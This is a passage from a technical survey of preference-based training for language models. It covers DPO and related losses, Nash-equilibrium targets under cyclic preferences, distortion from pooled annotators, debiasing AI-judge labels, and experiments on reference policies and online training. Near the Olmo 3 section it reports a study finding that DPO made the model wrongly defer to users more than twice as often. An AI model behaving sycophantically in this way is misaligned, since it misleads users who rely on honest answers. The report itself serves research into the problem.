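where + marks the preferred clip, − marks the other one, and γ reduces the weight of later steps. With a reference policy and γ = 1, this becomes the multi-step DPO loss. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a KL version of CPL.

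The same loss can therefore be right or wrong depending on what annotators judge. If they judged regret in the Safe–Risky example, they would prefer the Risky trajectory 73% of the time even when it failed, because choosing Risky was the better decision. The loss would then lead to the optimal policy. But judging regret is hard, because annotators would need to know how each choice turns out on average.

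Hejna and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons, CPL recovers the optimal policy if the regret assumption holds and the policy class is expressive enough. This is a global guarantee, unlike those for ZPG and Sign-SZPO. With finite data, however, CPL can favour actions missing from the data, as DPO can. Hejna and colleagues therefore give the rejected clip less weight, which favours policies that make the recorded actions likely.

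On five of six simulated robot tasks with one label per clip, CPL beat a method that first learned a reward. The simulated annotators followed the regret model, so these results do not show whether people follow it. With 100 or 500 real human preferences per dataset, the results were mixed. On one dataset for a simulated hopping robot, CPL scored 109 and the best reward-based method scored 89. On one for a walking robot, CPL scored 48 and the best reward-based method scored 77. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the single annotator for the walking dataset followed fixed rules that did not match the regret model.

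## What can be guaranteed when preferences are inconsistent or labels are biased?

Most guarantees for DPO assume that every label comes from one shared reward. This assumption fails if preferences form a cycle, if annotators disagree, or if an AI judge supplies the labels and its preferences differ from people's.

### A cycle that no reward can reproduce

Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each 60% of the time. A reward that reproduced these preferences would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. A cycle like this can arise even if everyone has a consistent ranking. For example, three equally large groups might have the rankings A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. Two of the three groups prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If people also answer at random 40% of the time, each majority falls from 67% to 60%.

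DPO and RLHF still return a policy, but that policy depends on how often annotators compared each pair. If they compared every pair equally often, the best-fitting rewards are equal, so training returns the reference policy. If they compared A with B ten times as often as each other pair, A's fitted reward is 0.17 above C's and 0.35 above B's. With a uniform reference policy and β = 0.1, DPO then gives A a probability of 0.83, even though people prefer C to A.

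Game theory offers a different target, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy is a *Nash equilibrium* of a game in which two players each choose a policy and people pick the better response. It is also known as a *minimax winner*. If a policy gives A, B and C probabilities a, b and c, its win rates in the cycle are

- ½ + 0.1(c − b) against A
- ½ + 0.1(a − c) against B
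- ½ + 0.1(b − a) against C.

The three differences in brackets add up to zero, so if none is negative, all must be zero. The target therefore gives each response a probability of 1/3. A policy that always answers A loses to C 60% of the time.

A minimax winner always exists. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that when a reward explains the preferences, the minimax winner is the policy that maximises that reward. The minimax winner is also less sensitive than the RLHF policy to small changes in the population. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, describe three groups of nearly equal size whose preferences almost cancel out. Without a KL penalty, RLHF gives all the probability to one response, and a tiny change in group sizes switches it to another, while the minimax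 winner stays close to an even split.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(w(y)/β),

where w(y) is the win rate of y against π itself. IPO's target has the same form but uses win rates against a fixed policy. The reference policy therefore still matters. If π_ref gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, the equilibrium for the cycle at β = 0.25 is about 0.69, 0.30 and 0.01. C becomes common only at a much smaller β. At β = 0.01, the probabilities are 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32.

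### Reaching the target through self-play

Munos and colleagues' method, Nash-MD, first fits a *preference model*, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people prefer. Unlike a reward model, it can represent a cycle. At each update, Nash-MD mixes the current policy with the reference policy and raises the probability of responses that beat the mixture:

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

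π_(t+1)(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(η · P(y beats m_t)).

Here η is the step size, which shrinks over time. After T updates, the KL divergence of the latest policy from the regularised equilibrium satisfies

KL(π_Nash ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(β²(T + 1)).

Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.01 takes about 12,800 updates at β = 0.25 and 8 million at β = 0.01. The bound has no coverage coefficient, because the proof assumes exact win rates for every response and a separate probability for each. In practice, a preference model has to learn the win rates from comparisons, so coverage still matters. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ye and colleagues analyse a version in which the preference model belongs to a finite class, with either fixed or new data.

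The best version of Nash-MD beat an RLHF baseline 60% of the time on Reddit summarisation, with PaLM 2 as the judge. It beat pure self-play, which leaves the reference policy out of the opponent, 59% of the time. Munos and colleagues caution that the RLHF baseline relied on a different learned model, so the experiment cannot show which approach is better.

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) compares responses from the current policy with one another and uses each response's win rate as its reward for the next update. Swamy and colleagues, who introduced the method, prove that the average of the policies from T rounds approaches a minimax winner. For single decisions, this average policy's worst win rate falls short of 50% by at most order √(log|A|/T), where |A| is the number of possible responses. The number of rounds needed for a given shortfall therefore grows in proportion to log|A|,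 which is only 573 even for 10²⁴⁹ responses. But this result also assumes exact win rates.

In simulations with three options and cyclic preferences, SPO found the minimax winner almost exactly, while a method with a reward model usually settled on a single option. The method with a reward model did better than SPO on some robot tasks with randomly flipped labels, probably because fitting a reward model averages out noise.

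Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) turns each SPO-style update into a regression problem. Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, compute each response's win rate w_t against the current policy π_t and aim for

π_(t+1) ∝ π_t · exp(w_t/η),

where a larger η now means a smaller step. They fit this target with a DPO-like loss that uses π_t as the reference policy and replaces the annotator's choice with the soft label σ(w_t(y₁) − w_t(y₂)). With N pairs, the average squared distance between the fitted policy and the target is at most of order C_t · R_max² · log(|Π|/δ)/N. The distance here is total variation, the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of responses. The coefficient C_t measures how well the sampled pairs cover both policies.

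Sampling from π_t limits how poorly the samples can cover the exact target, because one exact update can multiply a response's probability by at most e^(1/η). A response with a one-in-a-million probability therefore stays rare for many updates unless η is small.

Rosset and colleagues also show that each exact update beats the policy before it. In a cycle, this does not mean the policy is getting closer to the equilibrium. Suppose the current policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and η is 0.1. The update changes these to 0.54, 0.22 and 0.24. The new policy beats the old one 50.4% of the time, but C beats the new policy 53.2% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the old one. Repeated updates oscillate instead of settling on the even split, as they do with IPO when each round replaces the reference policy. This is why the convergence result concerns the average policy.

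| Method | Where preferences come from | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | A learned preference model | The latest policy converges to the regularised equilibrium |
| SPO | Direct queries to a judge, or a learned preference model if the data are fixed | The average policy converges to a minimax winner |
| DNO | Direct queries to a judge, which was GPT-4 in the experiments | Each update is accurate if coverage is good; convergence of the average relies on SPO's theorem |

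All three methods avoid a reward model but still need something to judge new responses throughout training. Nash-MD replaces the reward model with a learned preference model. The practical version of DNO is close to iterative DPO, with GPT-4 ranking the model's responses alongside its own. This training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 7% to 33%. GPT-4's responses also gave the model good examples that it might not have produced itself, so the result is only partly evidence for self-play.

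### Why covering the target policy is not enough

Huang and colleagues prove that single-policy coverage guarantees are impossible for this target under general preferences, because a policy's quality depends on every opponent, including opponents that produce responses missing from the data.

An example with three responses shows the problem. The data contain A and B in equal numbers and never C, and people are evenly split between A and B. Consider two possible populations:

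- In one, people prefer A to C 70% of the time and always prefer C to B. The minimax winner always answers A.
- In the other, A and B swap places, so the minimax winner always answers B.

The target has an L1 coefficient of only 2 in both cases. But the data look the same in both, and more comparisons of A with B would not help. The best compromise policy chooses A and B with probability 2/7 each and C with probability 3/7. Whichever population is real, some response beats this policy 58.6% of the time.

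A shared reward rules out this situation. If people are evenly split between A and B, the two have equal rewards, so C must beat both equally often. A learner can then match the policy that always answers A without any information about C.

Huang and colleagues also show that an iterative self-play version of χPO works under a condition they call local coverage. It is stronger than single-policy coverage but much weaker than coverage of every policy. It is also weaker than unilateral coverage, an earlier condition that requires the data to cover the target policy paired with any possible opponent.

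### What pooled comparisons optimise

Annotators who disagree cause problems even without a cycle. *Distortion of AI Alignment*, by Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, assumes that each person has their own utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(s · (u(y₁) − u(y₂))). The number s measures how reliably people choose what they like better. At s = 4.6, a person chooses a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 in 99% of comparisons.

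DPO and RLHF pool all annotators' choices and fit a single reward. If annotators compare responses drawn independently from a sampling policy, this reward ranks responses by their Borda score, which is their average win rate against that policy. As the KL penalty weakens, both methods move towards the response with the highest score.

A high win rate does not imply high average utility. Suppose 18% of people get a utility of 1 from A and 0 from B, while the other 82% get 0.1 from B and 0 from A. At s = 4.6, B wins 50.4% of the pooled comparisons, even though its average utility is 0.082 and A's is 0.18. This happens because the logistic curve flattens, so a preference ten times as strong moves the choice probability only about four times as far from 50%.

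Gölz and colleagues measure this loss by *distortion*, the best attainable average utility divided by the average utility of the learned policy, in the worst case. They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)),

even with unlimited comparisons. At s = 4.6, D is about 2.3, so the guarantee can be no better than about 43% of the attainable utility.

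| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nash target | D | D |
| DPO and RLHF | More than D, at most D² | Can grow exponentially with s |

For large s, D is about s/2, while the distortion of DPO and RLHF without a KL limit is at least about s. The worst results with a KL limit occur when the sampling policy differs greatly from the reference policy. To see why, take s = 4.6 and the following population:

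| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96% of people | 0.22 | 0 | 1 |
| 4% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.96 |

The reference policy splits nearly all its probability between A and B, and the KL limit keeps C rare, so training can only shift probability between A and B. If 99% of the sampled responses are C, the fitted reward depends mostly on how often A and B beat C. B wins 4.9% of those comparisons, because a small group loves it, and A wins 4.6%. DPO and RLHF then favour B, which has about a fifth of A's average utility. If the pairs came from the reference policy, annotators would almost always compare A with B directly, and A would win 70% of the time.

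The Nash target avoids this failure because its opponents are subject to the same KL limit, so the choice depends on how A compares with B. But its guarantee also needs more data when coverage is poor, because its finite-data error bound requires a number of comparisons that grows like 1/p², where p is the probability of the rarest response under the sampling policy. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of DPO and RLHF can be when the sampling and reference policies are the same. If the two responses in each pair shown to annotators are not drawn independently, the distortion can be unlimited.

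### Combining AI labels with human ones

AI labels are cheap, but a judge that favours long answers will favour them however many labels it gives. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, use a small set of human labels to estimate and remove this bias. Their method, debiased DPO, has four steps:

1. Calculate the DPO loss on N pairs with AI labels.
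2. Have the AI judge label the n pairs that people have already labelled.
3. On those n pairs, calculate how much the DPO loss changes when AI labels replace human ones.
4. Subtract the average change from the loss in step 1, and train the policy on the result.

If the two sets of pairs come from different models, step 4 weights each human-labelled pair by how much more likely it is under the model that generated the AI-labelled pairs. Suppose the AI judge chooses the longer response in 60% of pairs and people choose it in 40%. The human-labelled pairs show this 20-point difference, and subtracting it from the AI judge's rate recovers the human rate.

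The method's guarantee assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that the policy class can express their reward. Under further conditions on the model class, the difference in reward from the best regularised policy is at most of order

(1/(βε)) · [√(v/N) + √(vν/n) + √ν · (error in the weights)].

Here v measures the complexity of the policy class, and ν is the rate at which AI and human labels disagree. Without the further conditions, the first two terms shrink only as the inverse fourth root of the number of labels. Halving ν halves the number of human labels needed for the same accuracy.

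The factor ε is the smallest probability that π_ref assigns to any response. For 53-token summaries, ε is at most 10⁻²⁴⁹, so the bound is useless as a numerical guarantee.

The disagreement rate also can't fall to zero, because people disagree with each other. If all pairs were equally difficult and people agreed as often as InstructGPT's labellers did, even a judge that always picked the majority's favourite would disagree with about 16% of individual labels. With a less accurate judge, the correction can add more noise than it removes. Across 1,000 varied pairs, human labels alone estimate a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. The correction's standard error is about 1.0 point if the judge disagrees with people 10% of the time, but up to 1.9 points if it disagrees 37% of the time.

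Xia and colleagues tested the method with judges they had deliberately biased, which disagreed with the correct labels 33% to 37% of the time. Correct labels made up 20% of the data. Other models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 for summaries and dialogue, stood in for human annotators. The table gives win rates as judged by the models that supplied the correct labels.

| Task | Judge's bias | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels correct |
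|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | First response | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | Longer response | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | Response more typical of the judge | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

Debiasing closed between 29% and 55% of the gap to fully correct labels. The margins of error are about 1 point for the first two tasks and 2 points for dialogue, and they do not include variation between training runs. The main results also do not include DPO trained only on the correct 20% of labels, a simpler method that might do as well at these disagreement rates.

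Xia and colleagues also propose a debiased version of IPO. It corrects the AI judge's estimate of how often the policy beats π_ref, but it needs human-labelled data that cover every policy in the class. Its results were less consistent. On summaries, it scored 69.8% against 65.6% for ordinary online IPO when judged by Claude Haiku 5.5, but slightly lower, 67.0% against 67.7%, when judged by a GPT model not used in training.

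## How does the starting model affect results in language-model experiments?

Experiments show that the starting model affects the results of preference training, but rarely that coverage is the reason. A better starting checkpoint usually also writes better answers on average, and the chosen learning rate or β may happen to suit it.

### More supervised fine-tuning before DPO

*From SFT to RL* (2026) varied how much supervised fine-tuning (SFT) models received before preference training to detect security flaws in code. Starting from five passes through the fine-tuning data instead of one raised DPO's single-attempt score by a relative 34.9% and ORPO's by 14.5%. ORPO scored higher than DPO after one pass but lower after five. ORPO's supervised term can replace some of the missing fine-tuning. The fine-tuned checkpoints also improved with more passes, so the experiment does not separate the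 effect of coverage from that of average quality.

The starting model made almost no difference in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (2026), which tested whether a model could tell if two sentences mean the same thing. DPO reached 89.5% accuracy without any SFT, 89.8% after three passes of SFT and 90.1% after nine, compared with 89.9% for SFT alone. Coverage theory would predict this, because a model can easily try both of the task's two possible answers. The paper's own explanation is that the preference labels contained nearly the same information as the supervised ones.

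How a team fine-tunes the model can also matter. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) lowered the learning rate for SFT and kept the preference-training settings unchanged. The fine-tuned models improved moderately, but the gains after SimPO were larger, about 5 points for Llama 3 8B and 6 for Mistral. A lower learning rate may preserve a wider range of responses for preference training to choose from, or the unchanged SimPO settings may have suited the new checkpoints better.

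### Changing the reference policy

Most experiments change the initial policy and the reference policy together. In *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) separated the two. They trained a Mistral model and Tulu 2, each with 7 billion parameters, on 64,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback. They measured the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which was 7.57% for Mistral and 8.50% for Tulu 2 before training.

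| β | Mistral, own reference | Tulu 2, own reference | Mistral, Mistral Instruct v0.2 as reference | Tulu 2, Llama 3 70B Instruct as reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 18.74 | 9.79 |
| 1 | – | – | 20.25 | 11.17 |
| 0.1 | 14.03 | 9.38 | 19.58 | 10.31 |
| 0.05 | 13.29 | 9.96 | – | – |
| 0.02 | 16.06 | 10.46 | – | – |
| 0.01 | 16.25 | 7.86 | 17.18 | 9.16 |
| 0.005 | 12.36 | Degenerate text | 15.34 | 3.29 |

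With the usual reference policy, the best β was 0.01 or 0.02, well below the common setting of 0.1. At β = 0.1, Mistral's implicit reward ranked 72% of held-out pairs correctly, but the model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 49.5% of them, compared with 43.5% before training and 60.5% at β = 0.01. A reference policy that favours the worse response can therefore outweigh a correct implicit reward, as it does for B and C in the three-response example at β = 1.

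Removing the reference policy from the loss lowered Mistral's best score from 16.25 to 12.84 and lengthened its answers from 359 to 745 tokens. Whether DPO outscored ORPO, which has no reference policy, depended on β. In a comparable setting, ORPO scored 14.7, higher than an earlier DPO model trained at β = 0.1 (13.42) but lower than DPO at its best β.

Liu and colleagues found that a stronger reference policy helped only in some pairings. Mistral improved most with Mistral Instruct v0.2, which comes from the same base model, and Tulu 2 improved slightly with Llama 3 70B. When they swapped the references, Mistral's best score was 15.37, lower than with its own reference, and Tulu 2 reached 7.85, lower than before training. They suggest that the reference must resemble the trained model. A related theoretical reason is that a small policy may be unable to represent a reweighted version of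 a very different model. With only four pairings, the evidence for either explanation is weak.

Much of Mistral's gain may have come from imitating the stronger reference model. At β = 10, the loss on a pair nearly vanishes once the trained model favours the preferred response slightly more than the reference does. Training then mostly makes the model match the reference's relative probabilities, yet this alone more than doubled the score. The best result, 20.25, was no higher than the reference model's score of 20.55.

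*Pre-DPO* (2025) used a reference policy that had already been trained on preferences. With the same computing budget, this gave better AlpacaEval 2 scores than the usual reference. The method worked best when the reference had been trained on the same comparisons as the policy, which the paper attributes to better weighting of the examples. Updating the reference also weakens the overall constraint, which could explain part of the gain.

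### Recorded responses or fresh ones?

According to *Humanline* (2025), comparisons from 2024, including one by Ivison and colleagues, all show that online training can perform better than offline training but costs more and is less stable. Online DPO closed much, but not all, of the gap between offline DPO and PPO.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) also found a large gap between offline and online training, but this time online DPO performed about as well as reinforcement learning with GRPO. Every run started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the offline run, this model generated all the responses before training. In the other runs, the team periodically replaced the generating model with the latest policy. A rule-based checker labelled the mathematics answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the chat responses.

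| Training | Math500 accuracy | AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| DPO, new generator every 100 updates | 58.9 | – | – |
| DPO, new generator every 10 updates | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| DPO, new generator every 5 updates | – | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

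On math tasks, replacing the generator every 100 updates worked as well as replacing it at every update. This fits the theory of Kim and colleagues, in which the generator does not need constant replacement. On chat prompts, though, waiting 100 updates made training too unstable.

In some configurations, the reference policy changed along with the generator, so fresh responses were not the only difference between the runs. The chat reward model also favoured long answers, and responses grew longer during online training. Lanchantin and colleagues reduced this problem by using a length-adjusted reward to choose checkpoints, and AlpacaEval 2 also adjusts for length, but neither correction is perfect.

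Their mathematics runs also show a limit of online training. About half the time, the model's answers to a problem were all correct or all wrong, so the team could not form a pair and skipped the problem.

Smaller models seem to lose more from offline training. *Aletheia* (2026) compared offline DPO with GRPO for training models that judge computer code, measuring how well each model picked the best of several candidate programs. GRPO's lead shrank from 23.27 points with 1.5 billion parameters to 6.65 with 14 billion, and the smallest offline model did worse than random choice. Better coverage in larger models could explain this pattern, but model size also changes much else.

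Training on another model's responses adds a further mismatch. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that DPO learned slowly from responses collected for a different family of image-and-text models. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses first, then using the result as the reference policy, avoided the slowdown. Rafailov and colleagues did the same with their dialogue data.

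### How Olmo 3 uses DPO

The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and many of the ablations for its Olmo models, so readers can see in detail how it uses DPO. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pre-training followed by SFT, then DPO from the fine-tuned checkpoint, then reinforcement learning. Most of the rewards in the last stage come from automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction following. The institute's earlier Tülu 3 recipe uses the same order.

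For most of the DPO data, Qwen3 32B writes the preferred response to each prompt and the much weaker Qwen3 0.6B writes the rejected one, so no annotator is needed. The team calls this delta learning because the training signal is the difference in quality between the two responses. The label depends only on which model wrote the response, so it can be wrong for a particular pair.

The reasoning model with 7 billion parameters had an average benchmark score of 70.3 after SFT. More SFT on the responses from Qwen3 32B lowered the score to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same responses paired with the weak responses raised it to 72.9. Fine-tuning on preferred responses before DPO can therefore do harm when the model has already learned from better examples.

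The team also compared sources of preference data for the version without long reasoning.

| Preference data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 51.9 |
| Data from the previous Olmo 2 recipe | 55.5 |
| Newer response models and a better GPT judge | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always included | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response always rejected | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B preferred to Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
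| Both of the last two kinds | 60.4 |

Using a better judge and better response models did not improve results until the team also made the rejected responses worse, so annotator quality alone does not explain these results. The Bradley–Terry model may explain why contrast helps. If the reward gap is g and the better response wins with probability p, the information one comparison gives about how much their difference matters is proportional to g²p(1 − p). This is highest when g is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. The label is mostly noise if the gap is smaller, and nearly certain in advance if the gap is much larger.

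The theory is less useful for judging the effect of the responses' source, because guarantees such as the one for χPO assume that π_ref generated the data, and here two Qwen models did. The reasoning model's SFT data already contained many solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen model, which may reduce the mismatch. *Olmo 3* does not test how much this helped DPO.

Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving at around 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, while a mathematics score kept rising for longer. The team therefore tuned the size of the dataset, which amounts to early stopping.

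DPO also taught the model some unwanted behaviour. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model wrongly deferred to users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the rate stayed high after reinforcement learning. Training only on the Qwen pairs produced more of this behaviour than training only on the GPT-judged pairs. When two models differ greatly, they can differ in habits as well as ability.

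### Did anyone measure coverage?

Pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts, measures coverage more directly than average scores do.

The Olmo team measured pass@k for k up to 32 on problems from the AIME mathematics competition. The model scored higher after DPO than after SFT even at large k, although its outputs had become less varied. DPO therefore made more problems solvable, as well as making the model more consistent. The preferred responses came from a stronger model, so they may have contained solutions that the initial policy rarely found.

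Better coverage should also make the DPO model a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In single runs, its average score rose from 72.7 to 74.1 during this training, while the SFT model's rose from 70.1 to 71.9. The DPO model's lead shrank from 2.6 to 2.2 points, so these runs show that its advantage lasted, but not that reinforcement learning worked better from the DPO checkpoint.

*Sequent-Prover* (2026) trained models for formal logical reasoning and found that DPO mainly improved consistency. On a test of about 7,250 problems, the 4-billion-parameter SFT and DPO models both solved the same 7,213 at least once. DPO alone solved another 25 and SFT alone another 8, but the test left little room to improve. In a separate comparison with more room, the share of problems solved at least once in four attempts (pass@4) still barely changed, from 0.715 to 0.718, while the share solved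 in all four rose from 0.409 to 0.439.

Coverage before training may also predict the result. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models the same supervised fine-tuning and tested them on real software repairs. A pass@32 test of the base models ranked them in the same order as their final scores. However, two tests that did not measure coverage gave the same order, and three models are too few to tell the tests apart. The experiment did not include preference training.

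Existing experiments could provide more evidence of this kind. Lanchantin and colleagues generated 50 answers to every mathematics test problem but reported only average accuracy. The same answers would show whether online training had increased the number of problems the model could solve. The model's outputs became much less varied during online training, so it may have lost some solutions.

### Tuning and length as rival explanations

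Differences between starting models are hard to interpret unless the settings are tuned separately for each model. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst combinations were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model would beat the worst in about 84% of direct comparisons. The best model gained less than that over its SFT checkpoint, 176 points, and the worst settings left the model below that checkpoint.

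Good settings for one model were often bad for another. Nine combinations of settings ranked similarly for the two smallest models and similarly among the three largest, but every correlation between the small models' rankings and the large models' rankings was negative. The rankings also depended on the data. For the two largest models, the combination that worked best on the Olmo preference data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. When a study applies one setting to several starting models, its results may therefore reflect how well that setting suits each model.

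Choosing the setting with the lowest validation loss also worked poorly. On a scale from 0 (the best setting for chat quality) to 1 (the worst), these choices averaged 0.62. The theory predicts this, because validation loss measures only the average error on recorded pairs.

β = 0.01, the lowest value in the test, gave the best overall score at every size on the Olmo data. At that value, the exact optimum would multiply a response's odds by e¹⁰⁰ for each extra unit of reward. Training probably stops long before this point, so the learning rate and the number of updates also limit how far the policy moves. Guarantees that assume exact optimisation leave out this protection. Mahadik and colleagues ran each combination only once, so they could not measure variation between training runs.

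*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested several methods on school mathematics problems and found that their order changed with model size. At 1.5 billion parameters, SFT averaged 54.4%, DPO 49.1% and SimPO 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO gained 10.0 points over the starting model, DPO gained 8.0 and SFT only 0.6. Scores also varied between runs of the same method. Two DPO runs at 3 billion parameters that differed only in random seed scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

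Longer answers can also make a method look better, because AI judges tend to prefer them. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), Park, Ermon and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model on dialogue and on Reddit summaries. The preferred responses in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue), but DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β made them even longer.

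To correct this, Park and colleagues subtracted α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens in the response. The same derivation as for DPO then gives the loss

−log σ(βh + α|y_w| − α|y_l|),

so when the preferred response is longer, the length term explains part of the preference and the policy has less to learn from it. With this correction, models trained at a small β wrote answers about as long as those from ordinary DPO at β = 0.5. Their win rates were still higher, by close to 20% for dialogue and 15% for summaries. Length therefore explains only part of the benefit of moving further from the reference policy.
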